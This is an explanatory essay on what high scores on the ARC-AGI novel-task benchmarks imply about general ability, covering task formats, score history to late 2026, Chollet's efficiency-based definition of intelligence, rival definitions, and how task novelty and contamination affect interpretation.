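# What a High Score on a Novel-Task Benchmark Says About General Ability

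## The tests, and the argument from a high score to general ability

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems by their scores. Most benchmarks cover things a system can learn beforehand, such as school mathematics or programming, so a high score does not show how much the system worked out and how much it remembered. Researchers design novel-task benchmarks to remove that doubt by using tasks the system should never have seen. The best known are the three versions of ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs all three, along with yearly competitions for prize money.

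Many people take a high score on these tests as a sign of general ability, meaning the capacity to acquire new skills across many kinds of task rather than skill at any one of them. This inference matters more now because scores on each version have climbed from near zero to near the maximum, most recently in a little over five months. Its strength depends a great deal on what the tasks look like and how the organisers run them.

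### Grid puzzles

The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) set out the format. The solver gets a few pairs of grids, about three on average, each showing an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce its output.

In one of Chollet's sample tasks, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A miniature version could have three example pairs and a test input. In the first pair, the input is a black grid three cells high and seven wide, with a red cell at the left end of the middle row and a blue cell at the right end. In the output, the red cell is directly beside the blue one, and its original cell is black. So far the rule might be "move red five cells to the right", "push red rightwards until something stops it", or "bring red to blue". In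 the second pair, the red cell is at the top of a column and the blue cell is at the bottom, and red drops until it touches blue. This rules out the first two guesses. In the third pair, the red object is an L-shape of three cells that keeps its shape as it moves, so the rule applies to whole objects. The test input is a larger grid with a red square on the right and a blue cell on the left.

The solver has to produce the whole answer grid, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each test input, to cover slips and slightly ambiguous puzzles, but the limit was two by the time of the competition that *ARC Prize 2024* describes (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). The score is the share of tasks solved. Real tasks are bigger than the miniature, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and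 ten colours, and each one follows a different rule.

ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, keeps this format but makes the rules harder. Its designers wanted fewer tasks that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of simple programs, a method that had worked on nearly half of the hidden tasks in version 1. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) give an example in *ARC-AGI-2* in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that has its shape. In other tasks, the solver must place each object according to where the last one ended up. How a rule applies may also depend on some feature of the grid. These tasks test whether a solver can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, which a single-rule puzzle like the miniature hardly does.

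### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the worked examples with small games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, on which the player can use some of five keys, an undo command and a click on a chosen cell. The player has to work out by playing what the keys do, what the shapes stand for and what counts as winning. The game waits between moves, so quick reactions bring no advantage. The first level is easy enough that random key presses sometimes get through it, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

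One of these games has the code name tu93. The foundation doesn't publish the games' informal names because a name could give away the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tu93 as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols, but a new player knows none of that. The player presses a key, sees a patch of cells shift, and guesses that this is the piece under control. Where the piece stops, there may be a wall. The player still has to discover what happens on meeting a guard, where a patrol will be after the next move, and which event ends the level, and each experiment uses up a move. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, a place to write and run code, the model wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, then one to predict the patrols. It checked its predictions against what it observed.

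The ordinary test has no such workshop. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest tells the model to reply with an action and says that it will see its whole reply again on the next turn, so a model can leave itself notes.

### What the designers assume and what they hide

Chollet chose such bare material because, if a puzzle drew on language or history, a solver might fail for lack of knowledge or succeed by recalling it. He therefore listed the priors, the knowledge a solver needs before it meets the task, and kept them close to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which children acquire very early. For the grid puzzles, the list covers objects that hold together and persist, acting towards a goal, counting and comparing small numbers, and elementary geometry such as symmetry,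 rotation, and inside versus outside. The games add simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing. Their designers ban letters, digits, pictures of real things, and conventions like green for "go". Chollet admitted in 2019 that the nature of innate human knowledge was an open problem and that he could not be sure his tasks captured it.

Hiding the tasks serves a different purpose. A developer who has seen a puzzle can solve it personally and write the solution into the program, and the score then measures the developer. Chollet wanted tasks that neither the system nor its makers knew. The organisers divide the tasks accordingly:

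- **Public sets** are open to everyone, for practice and demonstration. ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks, half for training and half for evaluation; ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games.
- **Semi-private sets** are for testing commercial models. Those models run on their makers' computers, so the organisers have to send the tasks there, with some risk that they leak. ARC-AGI-1 has 100 such tasks and ARC-AGI-3 has 55 such games.
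- **Private sets**, with the same numbers again, are for competitions. In the 2024 contest entrants handed over their programs, which ran on a machine with no internet access.

ARC Prize calls a score "verified" only if it comes from hidden tasks and the foundation's own testing process. Commercial models are normally tested on the semi-private set, while competition winners have scores on the private set. Scores on these two sets are reasonably comparable in ARC-AGI-2, because the designers matched the sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point. The public games of ARC-AGI-3 are easier by design, and the foundation keeps scores on them off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players.

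### The record from 2020 to 2026

Most of the scores below come from the foundation's own publications. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) covers a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that generates long chains of reasoning before it answers, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) covers that year's competition. The July 2026 figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The December 2026 figures come from a short news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, so those rows are less reliable than the others.

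A harness is the software that passes the task to the model, stores its notes or memory and carries out its moves. ARC Prize reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for all models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features.

| Date | Version | System | Score | Test condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
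| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% | Public evaluation set, plain prompt | Chollet and colleagues (2024) |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% | Semi-private set, plain prompt, one attempt | Chollet and colleagues (2024) |
| Dec 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 75.7% | Semi-private set, 6 samples per task | ARC Prize |
| Dec 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 87.5% | Semi-private set, 1,024 samples per task | ARC Prize |
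| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3, released version | 3.0% | Semi-private set, medium reasoning effort | Chollet and colleagues (2025) |
| Nov 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC (competition team) | 24.03% | Private set, competition rules | *ARC Prize 2025* |
| Dec 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model (competition entrant) | 91.25% | Private set, competition rules | Faisal |
| Mar 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Semi-private set, common prompt, no tools | *ARC-AGI-3* |
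| Jul 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official harness | The Decoder |
| Jul 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official harness | The Decoder |
| Sep 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private set, Standard harness | ARC Prize |
| Sep 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private set, Provider Adapter harness | ARC Prize |
| Dec 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter harness | Faisal |
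| Dec 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs (competition team) | 72.56% | ARC-AGI-3 competition | Faisal |

The percentages measure different things. In the grid puzzles, a score is the share of tasks solved. In the games, it depends on how few moves the player needed compared with people, so a system can finish some levels with many extra moves and still score close to zero. Chollet and colleagues advise against reading anything into ARC-AGI-2 scores under 5%, which may come from luck or crude rules of thumb. The 3% score from May 2025 therefore showed essentially no sign of the ability.

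The systems also differ in kind. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose commercial model, while ARC Prize describes the competition entries as purpose-built for its contest and limited to a small computing budget. A specialised program's score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 shows that a system made for the puzzles can solve them with little computing power, but it is much weaker evidence about AI systems in general.

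Even with those cautions, progress has been strikingly fast. It took five years for a system to score well on the first version. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both still scored below 1% on the third version when the foundation studied 160 of their games. Astra's two scores came on 3 September 2026, less than half a year after that version launched.

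### The argument, premise by premise

Chollet made an early version of the argument in 2019, when he suggested that a program able to solve his puzzles at a human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. He reasoned by analogy with intelligence tests, which resemble his puzzles and predict how well people do at other mental work. He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them with the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope, in 1973, that progress in chess would bring progress in thinking generally. He also warned that the claims would fail if a program could solve the puzzles by a shortcut.

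Spelled out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. **General ability is the efficient learning of new skills.** This is Chollet's definition in brief. Someone who means by general ability a broad stock of competence, or reliability over months of work, can accept every score in the table and still ask what it has to do with the matter.

2. **The tasks were new to the system.** Secrecy keeps the exact tasks out of the training data. It does not keep out similar ones, and the foundation itself believes that leading models trained on large numbers of tasks resembling those of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their makers intended it.

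3. **The comparison with people is fair.** "Human level" is an empty phrase until one knows which people took the test, what they were trying to do and what help they had.

4. **The resources spent do not explain the result away.** A method that searches through candidate answers can always score higher if someone pays for more search. Chollet and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a score belongs to a method together with a computing budget, and not to the method alone. The preview of o3 needed about 172 times as much computing for its higher score as for its lower one.

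5. **The ability belongs to the system about which one draws the conclusion.** The o3 that OpenAI released to the public was not the o3 that ARC Prize had tested in preview, and at medium effort it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1. With Astra, the same model has two very different scores under two harnesses.

6. **The ability carries over to other tasks.** Learning a maze with patrols in a few dozen moves is of little interest in itself. It matters if the same system can also learn an unfamiliar job, and in 2019 Chollet listed the lack of evidence on this point among the weaknesses of his test.

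These premises and a high score imply that the system has general ability, or at least much more of it than systems that scored low.

Not every conclusion requires all six premises. For example, one might claim only that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, can work out unfamiliar games of this type in fewer moves than most people. That claim depends on the tasks being new, the comparison being fair and the system being described correctly. It doesn't depend on a definition of general ability or on carry-over to other work, and the money spent hardly affects it. A broader claim about intelligence as such depends mostly on the last premise.

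The premises also depend on one another. If a developer trained a model on millions of puzzles much like the hidden ones, the second premise becomes doubtful, and so does the sixth, because practice at one type of puzzle is a poor reason to expect success at anything else. If a high score came from enormous search, doubt about the fourth premise extends to the first. A system that needs thousands of tries to find a simple rule has solved the task, but it is hard to call that efficient learning.

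### Two readings at Astra's launch

ARC Prize, which runs the test, and the company with the highest score drew different conclusions on the same day. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone and a step change in what frontier models can do. It also recalled its earlier position that saturation would not be proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

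Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "I think it might be about this model". He was guessing at a future judgment, and he hedged with "I think" and "might". OpenAI also published results in mathematics, programming and computer security, so it did not rely on ARC-AGI-3 alone. Still, his remark treats Astra as a plausible candidate for AGI, a label ARC Prize declined to give it.

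Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize is a neutral judge. OpenAI was selling the model, and ARC Prize, which builds such tests, was already planning the next one. But ARC Prize had urged caution before Astra. When the o3 preview broke the record in December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" and predicted that the model might score below 30% on the coming second version, even with heavy computing. The released o3 later scored 3% on that version at medium effort. It was a different model and used less computing, so the prediction was never strictly tested, but the result supports the general warning that a model with a high score on one version may not score well on different puzzles.

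A critic could call ARC Prize inconsistent. In 2024 Chollet and colleagues cited the poor scores of leading systems as clear evidence of what those systems lacked, but now they decline to treat high scores as proof that systems have gained it. The two positions are compatible if general ability requires solving such puzzles but also requires other things. However, a low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model had a fair chance to show it. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different way of keeping its memory, which suggests that the set-up contributed more to some low scores than anyone assumed.

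## General ability as efficiency in learning new skills

The first premise of the argument equates general ability with efficient learning. This idea responds to an old problem in AI research. Machines kept mastering tasks that seemed to demand intelligence, but they could do nothing else. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

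### How developers can buy skill

Strong chess is a reasonable sign of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing the openings or has time to play a million games, so a strong player must have learned a lot from fairly little. Chollet (2019) argues that this inference fails for machines because developers can write their own knowledge of the task into a program or give it as much practice as they like. With enough of either, the program can reach any level of skill. At the extreme, it could store a vast table of positions with a good move for each and look up the nearest match, playing well without having learned anything it could use elsewhere.

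Chollet therefore focuses on generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones, rather than on skill, and he divides it into levels. A program at the lowest level faces no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when a program trained to tell cats from dogs labels a new photograph. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations nobody foresaw, as a household robot would if it could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, and in 2019 Chollet's only examples of it were living things.

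This scheme also includes the requirement that a task be new to both the system and its developer. Chollet calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalisation.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require generalisation. In slightly lighter notation than his, the formula is:

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

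The fraction is based on algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Here the output is the solution to a task, meaning a program that performs the task well enough. If the shortest such program is 1,000 bits long, one can express what the system knew or learned as a share of those 1,000 bits. The terms are as follows.

- The scope is the set of tasks $T$ over which one wants to judge the system, and Avg is the average over them. On this view a system has no intelligence as such, only intelligence over some scope.
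- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough on a task, and $\omega_T$ is a weight that puts skill at different tasks on a common scale of value. Somebody has to choose both.
- $C$ is a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns the task. $p_C$ is the probability of that sequence, so the sum averages over the ways in which the learning might go.
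- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty. Take the system's starting knowledge, and add the simplest program that handles every practice situation perfectly. $GD$ is the share of the solution that these two together fail to supply. It is 0 when the test calls for nothing beyond practice, and approaches 1 when the test calls for something very different.
- $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system's starting state.
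- $E$ stands for experience. At each step of learning, some of the incoming data may tell the system something about the solution that it does not yet know. $E$ adds up those amounts, again as a share of the solution. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does repetition of a lesson already learned. A fact that the system keeps failing to absorb counts every time it arrives, so a slow learner can run up a total well above 1.

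### Same score, different intelligence

In a hypothetical example, systems A and B play a single game in the style of ARC-AGI-3, on a test that counts only the levels cleared. There is one curriculum, and the weight and the skill level are both set to 1, so only the fraction matters. The shortest program that plays the game well is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 200 of those bits, for instance the knowledge that objects persist and that walls block movement, and both end up clearing every level.

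System A learns each of the other 800 bits the first time play reveals it, so its $E$ is 0.8. System B has to run into the same guard many times before it works out what guards do. Counting every time B receives information it hasn't yet learned, the total is 3,800 bits, so its $E$ is 3.8. Half of the solution goes beyond what starting knowledge and the practice levels supply, so $GD$ is 0.5 for both. A's intelligence is therefore 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5, while B's is 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.8), or 0.125, a quarter of A's despite the same score.

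System C has as much experience as B, but gained much of it on hundreds of similar mazes with guards. The simplest program that handles all that practice, together with C's starting knowledge, already supplies nine tenths of the solution, so $GD$ falls to 0.1. Finally, system D is a program with the entire solution written into it by somebody, like the one ARC Prize released to replay human moves on the public games.

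| System | Levels cleared | $GD$ | $P$ | $E$ | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quick learner | 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B, slow learner | 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.125 |
| C, practised on similar games | 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.025 |
| D, solution written in | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Final performance alone cannot distinguish these systems, so we also need to know their histories. ARC-AGI-3 captures part of that history by counting moves, a rough measure of experience within the game. This count would reveal B's practice but not C's, because C finished practicing before the game began.

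### What the formula leaves out

The denominator contains only information. System A's value would be 0.5 whether it worked out the rules with a moment's calculation or by testing ten billion candidate programs in a data centre. Chollet wrote that he had considered only efficiency in the use of information because he thought it the most useful angle for research at the time. He named other kinds of efficiency that could be built into the definition, including computation, time, energy and risk. Computation could mean the amount a system uses while it learns or the amount the finished skill uses when it runs. Risk matters to an animal that could die of a mistake while learning. He said these might be added as extra terms, but he did not say how much each should weigh.

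His foundation, ARC Prize, has since used a looser definition, in which the more intelligent of two entities is the one that uses its resources more efficiently. "Resources" covers much more than knowledge and experience. Since the o3 preview, ARC Prize has also reported the money spent per task as an initial proxy for efficiency. Cost is useful to know, but it can rank systems in the opposite order from the 2019 formula. A model may be cheap to run on a puzzle because its developer paid for enormous amounts of training beforehand, while a program that starts with almost no knowledge may need a lot of computing for every puzzle.

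The formula also counts relevant knowledge against a system, which some readers will resist. If a chemist masters a new synthesis in a day because she has thirty years of lab experience, her achievement shows less intelligence under the formula than the same achievement by a novice. That seems right for a measure of learning power, but it is irrelevant to an employer who wants to know what she can do next week. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes a middle position that seems sensible: efficient skill acquisition is surely one manifestation of intelligence, but the broad everyday notion probably does not reduce to it.

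### Which terms have numbers for a language model

For a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, the skill term is easy to fill in because it is the benchmark score. The test's designers choose the scope and the weights. Experience during the test is also fairly easy to approximate, since the organisers know that the solver had three example pairs, or made 400 moves, but not how many relevant bits those pairs or moves contained.

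Generalisation difficulty cannot be quantified, because no program can compute algorithmic complexity in general and outsiders do not know what a commercial model was trained on. Chollet could not quantify how much generalisation the tasks in his own test required, and he listed this as one of its weaknesses.

Measuring a language model's priors requires first defining the model's starting state. If it starts as the finished model at the moment the test begins, everything it retained from training counts as priors. If it starts as the untrained network, the training data counts as experience instead. The choice moves a large quantity between the two parts of the denominator, priors and experience. Outsiders cannot estimate that quantity under either definition, though they occasionally learn something about the training data. For example, OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview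 on 75% of the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, but shared no further details.

In 2019, Chollet already thought that nobody could list everything a system knows. He therefore proposed comparing only systems with similar priors, fixing those priors at the core knowledge all people share, and limiting practice. Commercial language models do not meet these conditions. *ARC Prize 2025*, which Chollet co-wrote, accepts that current AI systems' reasoning depends on what their training covered, and says that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way.

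Some very small programs come much closer. The same report describes CompressARC, a network by Liao and Gu with only 76,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its parameters start at random values, and it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for the shortest description of that puzzle, on the principle that a grid's underlying rule is a compact way to describe the grid. CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per task on one ordinary graphics card, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built symmetries of the grid into the network, so it does have priors, but anyone can find them by reading the code.

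GPT-4o had vastly more training than CompressARC but scored lower on ARC-AGI-1, though on a different set of tasks. Today's leading models score far higher than both. By Chollet's formula, CompressARC's 20% could still represent more intelligence than a commercial model's 90%, but nobody can currently do the calculation.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter begin from another everyday idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. They define its universal intelligence as:

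$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ now stands for the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue does very well in one complicated environment and badly in almost all others, so it would rank below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions led to reward.

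Legg and Hutter's formula has no terms for priors or for experience before the test, and they object to definitions that include efficiency requirements. By their definition, a model that could cope with almost any environment because it had read everything ever written would be highly intelligent. Chollet would first ask how much of what it did was new. The program that replays recorded moves scores zero under Chollet's definition because it generalised nothing, and close to zero under Legg and Hutter's because it fails everywhere else.

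ARC-AGI-3 suits this framework better than the grid puzzles do. Legg and Hutter favour tests in which the agent acts and observes the results, and criticise tests made of fixed patterns. But the semi-private set contains only 55 of infinitely many environments, and designers chose those games because people can learn them. A high score raises the estimate of universal intelligence only to the extent that the other environments resemble these games.

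Nobody can compute the full quantity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would do on such a test and wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare quite well with people, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

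### The general factor and the cognitive profile

Psychologists know general ability as a statistical pattern. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, *g*, is what the scores have in common. The leading account is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes as a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs and can't be observed directly.

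The grid puzzles resemble Raven's matrices, a test in which people pick the shape that continues a pattern. Raven's test is among the most *g*-loaded available, which means that a person's score on it is an unusually good predictor of their scores on other tests. This relationship depends on facts about people, so it may not hold for a machine with a high ARC score. Legg and Hutter note that IQ testing relies on the assumption that the person taking the test is not a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but not for a computer. Chollet makes a similar point with physical fitness. People who do well in one sport tend to do well in others, but this results from how human bodies work and is little evidence about a body built differently. An ARC score is evidence of something like *g* in machines only if scores on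 different tests are also correlated across machines, which researchers have to establish from AI benchmark results.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same theory differently. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems out of 100, with up to ten points for each of ten abilities. These include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, the storage of long-term memories, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but, like GPT-4, scored zero for storing long-term memories.

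Under this scheme, an ARC result belongs mainly under "on-the-spot reasoning", which includes discovering a hidden rule and inferring one from feedback. GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points there, so perfect reasoning could have added only three to its total. Visual reasoning and working memory might add a little more. But a system could play every ARC-AGI-3 game perfectly and still score zero for long-term memory if it remembered nothing of them the next day.

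*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the scheme's precise human reference group and its roots in a century of test construction, but argues that the definition does not settle whether success on request is enough. The scheme's plain average also lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* treats general intelligence as adequacy across all the abilities and compares models under a range of averaging rules. One of these is the geometric mean, which gives a total score of zero if any ability scores zero.

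Legg and Hutter's worry about special-purpose algorithms also applies here. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer it, because their definition is not tied to a fixed set of questions and testers can always use the best evaluations available. Their definition leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so even a score of 100 would not directly predict which work AI could take over.

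### The remaining gap between people and AI

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and nobody can test them all one by one. In its report on the o3 preview, ARC Prize therefore used a simpler criterion, that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Such tasks still existed at the time, since even at its highest compute setting the o3 preview failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, and those tasks were straightforward for people.

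A system may have general ability even if someone can still create such a task, as an example from Chollet shows. People are good at finding a short route through a scatter of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. An alien who found long routes easy could keep setting puzzles that are easy for aliens and hard for people, but would be wrong to conclude that people have no general intelligence. People might make the same mistake about a machine with an odd blind spot. Closing the gap between people and the system is necessary only if general ability means ability over the human range of tasks. Chollet accepts that restriction, but Legg and Hutter do not.

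Suppose instead that nobody can any longer create a task that is easy for people but hard for the system. That would be remarkable, but it would not show that the system has abilities that people lack, or that it can do things ordinary people find hard, such as proving theorems or removing an appendix. A system could match people at everything they find easy and still be unable to learn surgery. Since people can learn surgery, that system would fall short of ARC Prize's own definition.

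A defender of this criterion could reply that hard skills are made of easy steps. A trainee surgeon learns one small thing after another, and a machine that learned each of them as readily would eventually learn surgery. The reply is partly right, but it assumes that the machine also retains what it has learned for years and notices what it needs to learn next. Ordinary people do both in their daily work, so tasks that require these abilities count as easy, yet no hour-long game includes such tasks. The criterion is therefore close to sufficient for human-level ability if "tasks" includes work that goes on for months, but far from sufficient if it means only puzzles short enough for a benchmark.

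It is also hard to know when the criterion has been met. Failing to think of a suitable task is weak evidence that none exists, especially when a small group is searching within a format it chose. ARC Prize has reopened the gap twice, with a second version and then a third on which leading models at first scored close to zero. After Astra's results, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Few ordinary people would find either of these easy, so if the next test covers them, it will measure abilities that ARC Prize's own criterion leaves out.

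## Whether the tasks were new, and how the system solved them

The second premise of the argument is that the tasks were new to the system. A puzzle can be new in one respect and familiar in another, as illustrated by the miniature puzzle in which a red object moves until it touches a blue one.

- **Unseen item.** The solver already knows this rule but has not met these particular grids.
- **Unseen rule.** The solver has done many grid puzzles, but none in which objects move until they touch something.
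- **Unseen format.** The solver has never met a puzzle made of example pairs, and first has to work out what the pairs are for.
- **Unforeseen by the developers.** The people who built the system did not prepare it for tasks of this kind. A company that guesses what a test will look like, and trains its model on thousands of home-made imitations, removes this kind of novelty without ever seeing a real task.

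A system needs little general ability to solve unseen items if it has trained on the rules behind them. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, trained a small network called VARC on examples of 1,600 grid puzzles, then tested it on new grids that followed the same 1,600 rules. It solved 17.6% of the new grids after training on three examples of each rule, and 77.4% after training on 24. The best large language model in the study scored 63.5%, but the language models had a harder task because they had to work out each rule from three examples, without VARC's rule-by-rule training. Ranking the systems' general ability by those last two percentages alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

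All three versions of ARC-AGI are designed to test systems on rules they haven't seen. ARC-AGI-3 also introduced a new format, but later systems may already have seen it, because anyone has been able to play the public games since March 2026.

### Three ways to keep tasks new

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, relies mainly on secrecy. Its problems are original and mostly unpublished, so a model should not have picked up the answers from the internet. Secrecy fails if the problems leak or if someone with access uses them in training.

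Hidden tasks also become a weaker test as they are reused. ARC-AGI-1 kept the same 100 private tasks through four competitions, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers reported about 10,000 scores on them to entrants. Each score reveals a tiny amount of information about the tasks. Suppose an entrant submits two versions of a program that differ in one detail, and the second scores a point higher. The entrant keeps that detail and tries another. After enough rounds, the program fits the private tasks better than it would fit 100 new ones, even though the entrant has never seen the private tasks.

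Other tests rely on problems being recent. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and a model that finished training before the contest can't have seen them. Models trained after the solutions appear online may have. Even new problems may be solvable with known methods, since many past contest problems and their solutions have been published. *ARC Prize 2025* cites AI systems' gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad as support for its view that these systems reason well in fields their training covered.

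ARC tries to keep its tasks new through their design as well as through secrecy. Each task follows a different rule and needs only core knowledge, so preparation should help little, even for someone who knows the format well. This is the most ambitious of the three approaches, and it fails if the rules vary less than they seem to. Between them, brute-force programs solved nearly half of ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks by trying combinations of simple operations, so many of the supposedly different rules must have been short combinations of the same operations.

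### What the o3 preview's training allows one to conclude

OpenAI had trained the o3 preview, which set the record in December 2024, on about 300 of the 400 tasks (75%) in ARC-AGI-1's public training set. The 75.7% score came from 100 semi-private tasks that were not in that set, each of which was supposed to have its own rule. The format was therefore familiar to the model, but the tasks were new and their rules were meant to be.

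The score therefore supports the claim that the preview could work out new rules in a type of puzzle it had practised. It doesn't show how the preview would have coped if the type of puzzle had also been new to it. ARC Prize acknowledged at the time that it had not tested a version without the ARC training, so nobody could say how many of the points came from practice.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, although some indirect exposure was likely because the public tasks are widely available online. The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. The difference between 53% and the earlier 75.7% doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because the released o3 was a different model, had less computing available at test time,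 handled images, and had further training for chat and other products. Any of these changes could have lowered its score. At medium effort it also failed to return answers for seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong.

GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same set, and its training data probably also included some of the public tasks. The released o3 solved about ten times as many without direct training on ARC. Training on ARC tasks may well explain part of the preview's lead over the released model, but it can't explain most of the advance since GPT-4o.

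ARC Prize later described the training material more loosely, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that 75% included public evaluation tasks, the preview's 82.8% on those tasks would mean very little. The semi-private score would still be informative, because those tasks were not public.

### New versions as natural experiments

Each new version of ARC-AGI creates a natural experiment by testing existing models on tasks that their makers had no chance to study. If a model's earlier score reflected a broad ability to work out unfamiliar rules, much of that ability should carry over to the new tasks, whereas a score that depended on familiarity with the earlier tasks should fall sharply.

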